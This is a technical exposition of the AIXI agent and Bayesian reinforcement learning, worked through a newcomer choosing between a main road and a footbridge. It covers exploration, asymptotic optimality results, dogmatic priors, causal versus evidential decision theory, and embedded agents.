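Evidence is usually less clear-cut than this. Suppose R gives a reward of 1 on nine mornings out of ten in environment A and on one morning out of ten in environment B, with the weights still at 0.45 and 0.55. The first trial now succeeds with probability 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.46. If it succeeds, A's weight rises to about 0.88 and R is the better choice for the second morning. If it fails, A's weight falls to about 0.08 and S is better. The expected total from trying R first is 0.46 + 0.37 + 0.324 = 1.154. The second term is the chance that R succeeds on both mornings, and the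 third is the chance of a failed first trial times the 0.6 from S. The total is less than the 1.2 from choosing S twice, so the newcomer should stay on the main road. Trying R gives up 0.14 in expected reward on the first morning, slightly less than before, but the weaker evidence adds only 0.094 on the second.

No part of these calculations required the newcomer to decide that it was time to explore. They only compared totals.

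### Planners that leave the learning out

Many simpler planners update their beliefs correctly after each percept but ignore those future updates when planning. One such planner keeps its current weights fixed throughout the tree. With two mornings left, it values choosing R first at 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05, because under fixed weights S always looks better for the second morning. It values choosing S on both mornings at 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so it picks S.

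A longer horizon doesn't change the frozen planner's choice. With n mornings left, it values taking R first at 0.45 + 0.6(n − 1), which is always 0.15 less than the value of taking S every morning. With a hundred mornings left, it compares 59.85 with 60 and takes the main road, where AIXI-style planning would put R ahead by more than 17. The frozen planner can still learn, and if someone reported that the bridge was open, it would update and switch at once. But taking S gives it no information about the bridge, so A's weight stays at 0.45 for all hundred mornings.

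Another shortcut is to plan only for the most likely environment. Here that is B, where R gives a reward of 0 and then S gives 0.6. The planner compares this total of 0.6 with the 1.2 from choosing S twice, and also picks S. It can make the opposite mistake too. If A's weight were 0.55 and one morning remained, it would treat the bridge as certainly open and take R, for an expected reward of 0.55, although S would give 0.6.

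Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, tested a relative of this planner, the minimum description length agent, which plans only for the simplest environment that its history hasn't ruled out. The agent was placed in a grid maze whose layout it knew, but it didn't know which tile held the reward dispenser. It failed when the dispenser gave rewards only some of the time. Its simplest hypothesis might put the dispenser on a nearby tile, and repeated visits without a reward would make that very improbable but never impossible, so the agent would never move on. In a maze without randomness, where the dispenser was in one of the simplest locations, the agent did well by searching tile by tile outwards from the start. A mixture agent with a short horizon and equal weight on every location went into the deeper parts of the maze too early. Planning for a single model therefore isn't necessarily worse in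 practice when the agent's ranking of models suits the environment.

A third method is Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random according to the posterior weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. In the bridge example it tries R on 45% of first mornings, whatever the horizon. If it draws afresh each morning, it earns about 1.18 on average over two mornings, slightly less than someone who never looks at the bridge. Random choice guarantees some exploration, so over a hundred mornings this agent would do far better than the frozen planner. But in the maze, Aslanides found it much slower than the mixture agent. It did not find the dispenser in the first fifty steps in any of fifty runs. He attributes this to the agent tending to commit for too long to plans that suit only the environment it has drawn.

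A planner can account for its future learning without computing a posterior at every node of its tree. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes a method that draws one environment at the start of each simulated future and keeps to it, without updating, until the simulation ends. Thompson sampling also draws one environment, but this planner combines the results of many simulations before it acts, and it groups them by the history each one passed through. Out of a hundred simulations for the newcomer, about 45 would use environment A and 55 environment B. Every simulation that reaches the point "tried R and it paid" uses environment A, so the average for R at that point is 1. Every one that reaches "tried R and it paid nothing" uses B. Grouping the simulations by history therefore gives the environments the right proportions at each point,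 and the paper proves that with unlimited samples the method converges on the Bayes-optimal policy. A planner's later choices must be able to depend on what it will have seen by then. The frozen planner goes wrong because it values those choices as if the percepts on the way carried no information.

### Exploration without a bonus

Designers often make reinforcement-learning systems explore by adding a mechanism such as occasional random actions or an extra reward for trying what is unfamiliar. AIXI needs no such mechanism. Its planning tree includes the better choices that useful information makes possible, so an action that reveals such information already has a higher value. *From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI as implicitly solving the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, and adds that the agent naturally stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain.

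A reward bonus can stand in for planning over future learning, and it takes less computation. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes one such method, the Bayesian Exploration Bonus of Kolter and Ng, which freezes the posterior during planning and adds a reward for each action that shrinks as the agent gains experience with that action. Because beliefs don't change inside the tree, the planner only has to consider physical states, not every combination of states and beliefs. With five states and a horizon of ten steps, the full problem has about ten million reachable combinations. The method is guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the Bayes-optimal policy on all but a limited number of steps.

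In the bridge example, a frozen planner values each trip over the bridge at 0.45, so it needs a bonus of more than 0.15 before it will try R with two mornings left. The same bonus would also send it to the bridge on the last morning, when the discovery is of no use. AIXI-style planning needs no hand-set bonus. Under the same equation, the information from a trial is worth 0.18 with two mornings left, 1.62 with ten, and nothing with one.

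A designer also has to decide what the bonus should reward, and surprise can be a poor choice. Aslanides ran agents that sought out improbable percepts in a maze containing a source of random noise. They stayed with the noise and stopped exploring, because it kept producing improbable percepts. A third agent, rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about which environment it was in, explored normally. Unlike AIXI, however, it would go on to map parts of the maze that have no bearing on reward. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the general point that optimal exploration reduces uncertainty only where doing so raises expected future returns.

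Some methods compromise between the full calculation and a fixed bonus. In 1999, Dearden and colleagues proposed estimating the value of information directly and adding it to an action's expected reward. Their estimate looks only one step ahead, which according to the survey can miss much of what an action would reveal. For example, a commuter may have to buy a lock, repair the bicycle and then ride it before learning anything, and a one-step estimate assigns no value to buying the lock.

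Without an exploration bonus, AIXI explores only as much as its prior and its horizon justify, which may be very little. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) points out that an agent that discounts heavily, counting later rewards for much less, has little reason to explore because it gives little weight to the time in which it could use what it found. In a demonstration in Aslanides and Everitt's *AIXI Tutorial Part II* (2018), a Bayesian agent in a maze with two dispensers settled for an inferior routine because, with its short horizon, further searching appeared to have no value.

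### Updating takes nothing from the plan

Planning in AIXI depends on learning at every level of the tree, but learning doesn't depend on planning. Bayes' rule computes an environment's new weight from its old weight and the probabilities that the environment and the mixture gave to the latest percept, without using any value, horizon or maximum. The reward is part of that percept, so it affects the weights, but only as data. When R yields a reward of 1, the newcomer learns that the bridge is open. The update doesn't depend on the newcomer's preference for arriving on time, and a sign by the canal reading "open" would have changed the weights in exactly the same way.

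The plan determines which data arrive, and so it influences how much the agent will learn. But under any plan, the weight the agent expects to give an environment after learning equals the weight it gives that environment now. Before trying the bridge, the newcomer gives A a weight of 0.45. Afterwards the weight will be 1 with probability 0.45 or 0 with probability 0.55, so the expected weight is 0.45. In the noisier case the possible weights are about 0.88 and 0.08, and the expected weight is again 0.45. The same holds for any action and any set of environments whose predictions add up to 1, so an agent that updates this way can't choose actions that it expects to make its beliefs more optimistic on average.

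Because of this one-way dependence, one can change either part of the equation and keep the other. Replacing ξ with the true environment μ gives AIμ, which plans by the same recursion but has nothing left to learn. Replacing the reward with a measure of knowledge gained gives the agents that Aslanides tested in the maze. These agents use the same kind of mixture and the same updating as AIXI but pursue a different goal. Aslanides and Everitt label the two parts in the formula for value, with a brace marked "Planning" under the rewards and another marked "Learning" under the percept probabilities.

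The labels "learning" and "planning" fit the symbols in AIXI's equation better than they fit the calculation, since the maxima and averages run over both parts together. Working out the best action requires knowing what the agent would believe in every branch, so one can't finish the planning first and add the learning later. But one can update the beliefs without any planning, which means the claim that AIXI learns and plans in a single calculation is true of how it chooses an action, not of how it forms its beliefs.

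Suppose two newcomers have kept identical diaries, but one leaves town tomorrow and the other is staying for a month. Both give a weight of 0.45 to the bridge being open. The one who is leaving takes the main road, while the one who is staying goes to the canal. By the next day they may disagree about the bridge, because only one has been there.

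## What is proved about AIXI and how it can fail to learn

A newcomer who never goes to the canal can be wrong about the bridge for life, even if they update correctly on everything else. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would avoid such errors well enough to act almost perfectly, on average over time, in every computable environment, but this is false. The guarantees AIXI does have are limited: one is true by definition, one also applies to every other policy, one holds only in restricted classes of environment, and one covers only the consequences of the actions the agent actually takes.

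Most of the theorems concern agents that live forever and discount later rewards, for example by giving each step's reward 90% of the weight of the previous step's. Value is then a weighted average of future rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do. The effective horizon is how far ahead the agent has to look before the remaining rewards hardly affect the value. An agent's shortfall, given the history so far, is the highest value any policy could achieve minus the value of the agent's own policy.

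| Property | What it requires | Does AIXI have it among all computable environments? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimality | The highest expected reward under the agent's own prior | Yes, by definition |
| Pareto optimality | No other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one | Yes, like every policy |
| Self-optimisation | Average reward per step approaches the best possible, in every environment, as the horizon grows | No, because no policy does |
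| On-policy value convergence | The agent's estimate of its own policy's value approaches the true value | Yes |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The shortfall, averaged over all steps so far, goes to zero in every environment | No |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The shortfall itself goes to zero in every environment | No, and no deterministic policy does |

### The guarantees that hold

The value of a policy under the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments:

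V(π; ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π; ν)

AIXI is defined as the policy that maximizes this sum, so it is Bayes-optimal by definition. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that the Bayes-optimal policy is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Because every weight is positive, such a policy would have a larger sum, which is impossible. The same argument limits how much a policy can gain in one environment by doing worse in another. If its value is 0.1 lower than the Bayes-optimal policy's in only one environment, its value can be at most 0.4 higher in an environment with a quarter of the weight.

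Pareto optimality is a very weak guarantee. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. For example, no policy of going to work does at least as well as staying in bed in every environment, because some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that stays in bed on the first morning and 0 forever to one that gets up. One can build a similar environment against any rival policy, starting from the point where the two policies first differ.

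Self-optimisation is a more useful property, and Hutter's theorem about it is the strongest result in AIXI's favour. If any policy is self-optimising in a class of environments, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is too. Suppose another policy's total reward is at most Δ below the best possible in every environment. The Bayes-optimal policy's weighted sum of losses over all environments can't exceed the other policy's, so it is at most Δ. That sum includes the loss in the true environment μ multiplied by its weight w(μ), so the loss there is at most Δ/w(μ). If Δ is 10 and the true environment has a weight of 1/100, the Bayes-optimal agent loses at most 1,000, which averages 0.001 per step over a lifetime of a million steps. The theorem compares agents with longer and longer lifetimes, and doesn't describe how a single agent performs over its lifetime.

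The theorem applies to Markov decision processes that are ergodic, meaning that some policy keeps returning to every state. For this class, Hutter sketches a crude agent that acts at random for about m^(2/3) of its m steps, estimates how the environment works, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. With a million steps, it spends 10,000, or 1%, on random actions, and the remaining estimation error lowers its reward by an amount of the same order. The Bayes-optimal agent's average reward approaches the same optimum without separate phases for training and use.

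For agents that discount future rewards, the result requires an effective horizon that keeps growing with age, which rules out the usual discounting by a fixed percentage. With a fixed horizon, exploring long enough to learn the environment always uses up a noticeable share of that horizon.

No policy is self-optimising in the class of all computable environments. For example, suppose that in one environment the left gate leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right gate to 0 forever, and that in another the rewards are swapped. The agent has to pick a gate before learning anything, so no policy can do well in both environments.

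On-policy value convergence does hold in the full class. As AIXI follows its policy π, its estimate V(π; ξ, h) approaches the true value V(π; μ, h) with probability 1. Like the bound on its prediction errors, this guarantee covers only the actions the agent takes.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined strong and weak asymptotic optimality and proved that, for any computable way of discounting, no deterministic policy can have the strong version. The newcomer's choice of routes can illustrate their proof. Suppose the main road gives a reward of 1/2 and the bridge gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of trips to the bridge, because each long run lowers its value by a fixed amount. So after some morning T, it never goes to the bridge H mornings in a row, where H mornings cover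 a quarter of the weight it puts on the future.

A second environment is the same except that, after morning T, H trips in a row make the bridge give a reward of 1 from then on. The newcomer never makes that many trips in a row, so their experience is identical in the two environments. They still get at most 1/2, while someone who went to the bridge every morning would get at least 3/4, so the shortfall stays at 1/4 or more. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* covers only deterministic environments, but its result applies to AIXI because AIXI is deterministic and those environments are among the ones it considers. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) cites this gap of 1/4 as a limit on AIXI, and proves a more lenient version of the property for a randomising agent called AIQI.

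Computable policies do even worse, because an environment can compute what such a policy will do next and reward every action except that one. The policy then gets no reward, while the best possible value is 1. For one discount function whose horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI had the weak version. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 and returned to the subject in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key step was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and the result holds for every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over the computable environments. They found this surprising because people normally assume that Bayesian agents handle exploration in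 a principled way.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small numerical example, which can be restated in terms of the newcomer. The bridge is unfinished and may never open. The main road gives a reward of 1/2, and the bridge gives 0 until it opens and 1 afterwards. The newcomer discounts future rewards by 10% a day. They assign a probability of 1/2 to the bridge never opening, 1/4 to its being open on the first morning (morning 0), and the remaining 1/4 to later opening dates, with less for each successive date.

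Going to the bridge on the first morning and then keeping to whichever route is better has a value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875. Never going has a value of 0.5, so the newcomer should go at least once. But if they go on morning 100 and find the bridge closed, the probability that it will never open is 102/103. Without another visit, the probability that it has opened can never rise above 1/103, so another trip on any later morning has a value of at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, which is less than 0.5. The newcomer therefore makes at most one unsuccessful trip from morning 100 onwards. If the bridge opens after their last visit, they lose half the available reward every day for the rest of their life.

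### A prior that rules out the evidence against it

In that example the newcomer stops after a fair amount of looking. Leike and Hutter showed that with some universal priors, AIXI never starts.

Their construction works for any computable policy, such as "always take the main road". Call the policy π, and let D be an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, D gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture gives D a weight of 1/2 and shrinks all the ordinary weights by the same factor:

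ξ′ = ½ · D + (ε/2) · ξ

Here ε is small and positive. Every computable environment still has positive weight, so ξ′ is a universal mixture. Leike and Hutter call its prior dogmatic.

If ε is 0.01, D has about 99% of the total weight. Leaving the main road then gives 0 with probability of about 0.99, and at most 1 otherwise, so the value of leaving is below 0.01. If staying on the main road has a value of 0.6, the newcomer stays.

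After a thousand mornings, D still has 99% of the weight. Bayes' rule shifts weight between environments only when they give different probabilities to what happened, and D and ξ give the same probabilities to everything that happens on the main road. A single trip by another route followed by any reward above 0 would reduce D's weight to zero, but the newcomer never makes that trip because D predicts disaster. They would leave the main road only if its value fell to about ε.

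The same change of prior does almost no harm to pure prediction. It corresponds to a universal machine on which programs are at most seven bits longer, which adds less than 5 to Solomonoff's bound on total squared error. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so its data eventually outweigh a bad prior. AIXI's data depend on its actions, so a bad prior can keep it from taking the actions that would correct that prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that no counterpart of the invariance theorem can exist for AIXI.

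A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any slot machine that pays something, or in any loop of states with some reward. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. This last failure doesn't occur if the agent's horizon is a single step, because the expected loss of later rewards then has no effect on its choice.

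Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for agents with a finite lifetime of m steps. The universal machine scrambles the agent's first m actions with a random string before passing them to the environment. The agent therefore expects the same percepts whatever it does, so every policy is equally good and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

Both priors are contrived, and their inventors call the machines behind them unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define one by how easily universal machines simulate each other, and proved that the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. A definition could instead require short interpreters to and from a reference machine, but someone would have to choose that machine. Even a natural machine wouldn't be enough, because Orseau's result covers every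 fixed prior.

The same dependence affects the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Shane Legg and Hutter defined the intelligence of a policy as its value averaged over all computable environments with the universal prior as weights, which is V(π; ξ). *From AGI to ASI* places universal AI at the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. On Legg and Hutter's measure, AIXI gets the top score by definition if the agent and the test use the same universal machine. If the test uses a different one, it can give almost all its weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, and many simple policies score close to 1. For some choice of machine, doing nothing gets almost the highest possible score. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike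 concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence and that every remaining optimality result for it is either trivial or dependent on the prior.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The wrong gate in the two-gate town leads into a trap, a part of the environment that the agent can enter but not leave. An agent's regret is how much it loses compared with someone who knew the environment from the start. Once the agent is in a trap, its regret can grow by a fixed amount at every step, so researchers can't simply require regret to be small.

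Asymptotic optimality avoids this problem by comparing the agent only with the best policy from its present position. Lattimore and Hutter point out the awkward result that an agent counts as optimal once it enters an inescapable "hell", since no policy could do better there.

An agent that satisfies the definition may even have to take such risks. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or permanently unable to reach the situations that could destroy it. They assumed that the true environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever. For any plan and any number n, there is a computable environment that matches the true one until the agent has tried the plan n times, and then gives maximal reward forever. The agent can't ignore this possibility for any n, so it has to keep trying every plan as long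 as the opportunity keeps arising. If each attempt at some plan carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%. They also proved a similar result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

AIXI can decline such experiments, and Cohen and colleagues call its decision to stop exploring reasonable in view of their theorem. But its caution comes from its prior, and an agent that assigns a deadly action a high enough expected reward will take that action.

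### Three ways to add exploration

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied a version of Thompson sampling that draws a new environment once every effective horizon. In every environment in the class, the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero. The true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps drawing it and acts well when it does. When the agent draws an environment that wrongly predicts higher reward, it acts on that prediction and so tests it. Under the dogmatic prior, about one draw in a hundred would come from outside D, and some of those draws would lead the newcomer to leave the main road.

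If the environment also lets the agent recover from mistakes, and the discounting meets some mild conditions, the average regret per step goes to zero. The method isn't strongly optimal, because the agent can start testing a plan that takes several steps and lose a fixed amount of value during the test. It runs such tests less and less often but never stops running them. Leike and colleagues left open whether the method is weakly optimal, though later papers describe it as weakly optimal.

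Thompson sampling is not Bayes-optimal, and it can earn much less reward than a Bayes-optimal agent. Suppose there are 101 routes to work. The first always gives a reward of 0.99. One of the others gives 1 and the rest give 0, and a newcomer knows this but not which one gives 1. Over a hundred mornings, a Bayes-optimal newcomer takes the first route every time and ends up 1 short of the maximum. Thompson sampling never draws an environment in which the first route is best, so it tries about fifty of the others before finding the right one, and loses about 50. The route it finds is only 0.01 a morning better than the first, too little to make up for that loss.

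BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, acts like a Bayes-optimal agent most of the time but explores in bursts. It starts a burst whenever the amount it expects to learn, measured by how far its posterior weights would move, exceeds a threshold that it lowers over time. During a burst it ignores reward and maximises information. If the prior has finite entropy (a measure of the agent's initial uncertainty), there is only a finite amount to learn, so the bursts become rare. This makes the agent weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon doesn't grow too fast. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

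Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, was the first agent proved to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed it to explore at random, with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. An agent that explores at random can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring at time step t falls to zero, for example as 1/t, whereas a deterministic agent's value drops each time it explores because it does so with certainty.

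Some discoveries take several steps, so Inq considers "expeditions" of every length. At each step it decides again whether to continue one, and it is less likely to follow longer ones. The proof requires a horizon that stays bounded as the agent ages. It does not guarantee that Inq avoids traps, and the 2020 theorem about destruction also applies to Inq.

The 2020 paper proposes a safer agent, Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose the action. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. In a simple test environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. However, its guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality because the mentor may be far from optimal, and the agent needs a mentor who can be trusted not to do anything disastrous.

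### Learning only what seems worth the cost

In all these failures, AIXI applies Bayes' rule correctly and its predictions about its own path become accurate, but it lacks data about the actions it doesn't take. It collects that data only when the plan with the highest expected reward includes those actions, and it calculates expected reward from its current beliefs. A mistaken belief can therefore keep AIXI from making the observation that would correct it.

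How much separate exploration helps depends on the environment. When mistakes are reversible and the horizon grows, a separate period of exploration gains nothing in the long run, as the self-optimisation theorem shows for ergodic Markov decision processes. In the full class of computable environments, BayesExp and Inq get their guarantees by partly restoring the separation between exploring and pursuing reward. Each has one rule for pursuing reward and another for pursuing information, and a mechanism outside the reward calculation controls when it switches between them.

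That doesn't make them better agents in every respect. AIXI is right by its own prior to leave the bridge alone after morning 100, just as the newcomer with 101 routes is right never to look for the best one. The prior is the weak point because the theory gives no reason why anyone else should accept it. If leaving the main road really did bring disaster, the newcomer with the dogmatic prior would be right to stay on it, and their diary would be exactly the same as if leaving were safe.

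## Whether an agent's own actions count as evidence

The newcomer's diary has two columns, one for what they did each morning and one for what they then saw. AIXI tests its candidate environments only against the second. The weights change when the newcomer sees the bridge, but deciding to cross it leaves them where they were:

w(ν | h, a) = w(ν | h)

The rule follows from Hutter's April 2000 model, in which actions are inputs. No environment assigns them a probability, so an action on its own can't favour one environment over another.

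### Watching a choice and making one

Suppose everyone who grew up in the town knows whether the footbridge is open. They walk that way on 90% of mornings when it is open and on 10% when it is closed. The newcomer assigns a probability of 0.45 to the bridge being open, then sees a neighbour turn towards the canal. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is open rises to 0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1), or about 0.88. This inference is sound because the neighbour's choice depends on whether the bridge is open.

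On another morning, the newcomer sees no neighbours and turns towards the canal. If they put their own choice through the same calculation, they get 0.88 again, although they have learned nothing about the bridge. On their last morning in town, they would then value the bridge at 0.88 and the main road at 0.6 and set off for the canal, even though the bridge is worth only 0.45 on the information they have. The state of the bridge is a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both people's choices and their results.

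Conditioning on an action means working out what is probable given that the action occurred, including whatever the action reveals about its causes. Intervening means setting the action from outside, which cuts the link between the action and its usual causes. The standard notation for an intervention, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, is do(a). If s is the hidden state, then

P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

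P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

Both formulas sum over the possible hidden states and differ only in the last factor. For an open bridge, that factor is 0.88 in the first formula and 0.45 in the second. AIXI's predictions have the second form, with its current posterior weights in place of P(s).

*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) argues for this treatment with the example of a statistician who fits a model to data and then draws simulated data from it. She would never use the simulated data as evidence, because they only reflect what the model already contained. If she gives them to the real source and it produces new data in response, she should judge each hypothesis by how well it predicted the response given her simulation, and ignore how well it predicted the simulation.

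A program that predicts its next action and then takes it can easily make the newcomer's mistake. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such mistakes delusions, and trained networks can make them too. They occur only when there is a hidden confounder. If the locals chose their routes by tossing a coin, P(s | a) would equal P(s), so the two formulas would agree and conditioning on one's own actions would do no harm.

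### When a choice does carry information

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) compare the two formulas on a pair of well-known problems. In the first, half the population carries a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Among the infected, 80% would pet a kitten, compared with 20% of the healthy. Infection lowers utility by 10, and petting the kitten raises it by 1.

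The second is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a clear box holding $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Before choosing, the agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty.

| Choice | Value if the choice counts as evidence | Value if the choice is an intervention |
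|---|---|---|
| Pet the kitten | −7 | −4 |
| Leave the kitten alone | −2 | −5 |
| Take the opaque box only | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Philosophers call the first way of calculating evidential decision theory and the second causal decision theory. The evidential agent refuses to pet the kitten because petting it would be bad news about its own health. Refusing doesn't improve its health, so the agent gives up a pleasure for no benefit. In Newcomb's problem, though, the evidential agent usually leaves with a million dollars and the causal agent with a thousand. At these stakes, the evidential agent leaves the clear box behind if the predictor is more than about 50.05% accurate.

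Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much its agents win, and conclude that neither evidential nor causal decision theory is the final answer. In both Newcomb's problem and the toxoplasmosis problem, the action is correlated with a hidden state that it doesn't cause, so the formulas alone can't determine which theory to use. The correlations have different origins, though, because the parasite affects what the agent feels like doing, whereas the predictor has worked out how the agent decides.

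An agent that reasons evidentially over several steps must also choose whether to treat only its next action or its whole plan as evidence. In a longer version of the parasite problem, the agent can first pay 4 units for a doctor to remove any infection. If it counts only its next action, it values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it goes. If it counts its whole plan, its plan to refuse any kitten it meets is evidence that it isn't infected, so it values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and doesn't go. Making a plan is enough to make this agent more optimistic about its health, which can't happen under AIXI's update rule.

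### A player outside the game

AIXI's rule assumes that the world has access to the agent only through its actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches a screen and presses buttons but does not suspect that the game is running their brain. The assumption is accurate for a chess program but less accurate for a robot, because the computer that chooses the robot's actions is an object in the robot's world. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a space probe that has to maintain and repair itself, and so needs a reliable model of its own workings.

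Suppose AIXI controlled a robot that could drop an anvil on the computer running AIXI. In some of its candidate environments, percepts stop after such an action, so AIXI can consider that everything might stop. In others, its actions have no effect from then on. But AIXI always assumes when planning that it will keep choosing actions by the same rule, and none of its hypotheses describes the machinery that chooses them. More data can teach AIXI what anvils do, but it can't correct this assumption, which is built into the model.

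The second half of the objection is that AIXI's definition ignores the time and memory that thinking uses. Agent and environment take turns, and the environment waits while AIXI searches its whole tree of futures. A person who deliberated that long would miss chances to act. Hutter answers that AIXI is an ideal for practical programs to approximate, so limits on computation are a problem for those programs. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't explain how an agent should behave when thinking uses up time or memory.

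Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, consider an agent simulated by its environment. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an unlimited grid in which each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. An agent there would be a finite patch of cells, always smaller than its world. They measure "interactivity", which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but still predictable from its past experience. An agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and an agent that stops learning scores lower than it could. This is an argument against fixing the parameters of any finite agent after training. However, it depends on a measure designed to reward continual adaptation, and an agent with some other goal might lose little by stopping.

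### Putting the actions into the model

The most direct way to model AIXI as part of its world is to use one universal mixture to predict both its actions and its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Like AIXI, it plans with the mixture's predictions of percepts, but each program's weight also depends on how well the program predicted the agent's actions. Joint AIXI therefore treats its own past actions, and the one it is considering, as evidence.

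Wyeth and Hutter test the joint mixture on an environment that copies the agent's action as its reward, so action 1 brings reward 1 and action 0 brings reward 0. AIXI's ordinary mixture learns this whatever the agent does, because its probability for the percepts can never fall below the copying environment's weight. Wyeth and Hutter adapt a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to show that, for some sequence of actions, the joint mixture's probability for the percepts falls to zero. This can happen because a program with the right copying rule can lose weight for predicting the actions badly.

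That sequence is incomputable, and an adversary would have to choose it. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would fail in practice. If the mixture's predictions are rescaled to add up to 1, it learns to predict every deterministic environment, whatever the actions, as long as percepts keep arriving. Whether this extends to environments with randomness is an open problem. Wyeth and Hutter take the difficulty of proving results about joint AIXI as support for Hutter's original decision to treat actions as inputs.

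A compromise between the two mixtures keeps the joint programs but updates their weights only on the percepts. Up to a constant factor, it gives the percepts at least as much probability as either of the other two. An agent can therefore use joint programs and still learn soundly about the world if its actions don't affect the weights.

Joint AIXI predicts its actions with one mixture of programs and then chooses them by maximising reward, so prediction and action are still separate processes. No program in the mixture can carry out that maximisation, which means Joint AIXI predicts its own behaviour using a hypothesis class that cannot contain it.

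### Hypotheses that include the agent

The same gap appears when two AIXI agents interact. Each is part of the other's environment, but AIXI considers only computable environments and is not computable itself. Both agents therefore lack a grain of truth, meaning that neither gives any positive weight to a correct hypothesis about the other.

Game theorists had already met this problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict one another, and end up close to an equilibrium, if each player's prior has a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet with a large class of strategies, because the class must also contain the best responses to beliefs about that class.

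Small classes are easy to find. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed step, or until somebody defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the class. The class of all strategies is too large to give each one a positive weight, and the class of all computable strategies fails because a player who simulates an opponent who is simulating them never finishes.

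In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided the regress with a hypothetical device they called a reflective oracle. Any program can ask it whether a given program, possibly the one asking, will produce a given output with probability above p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

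The oracle can be consistent because it may answer at random when the true probability equals the threshold it is asked about. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to output A, then outputs B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs A with probability exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed.

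Suppose an agent's hypotheses are all the programs that can consult such an oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, proves that the Bayes-optimal policy for this class is itself a program that can consult the oracle. The environment can therefore contain other equally powerful agents and still have positive weight in the agent's prior.

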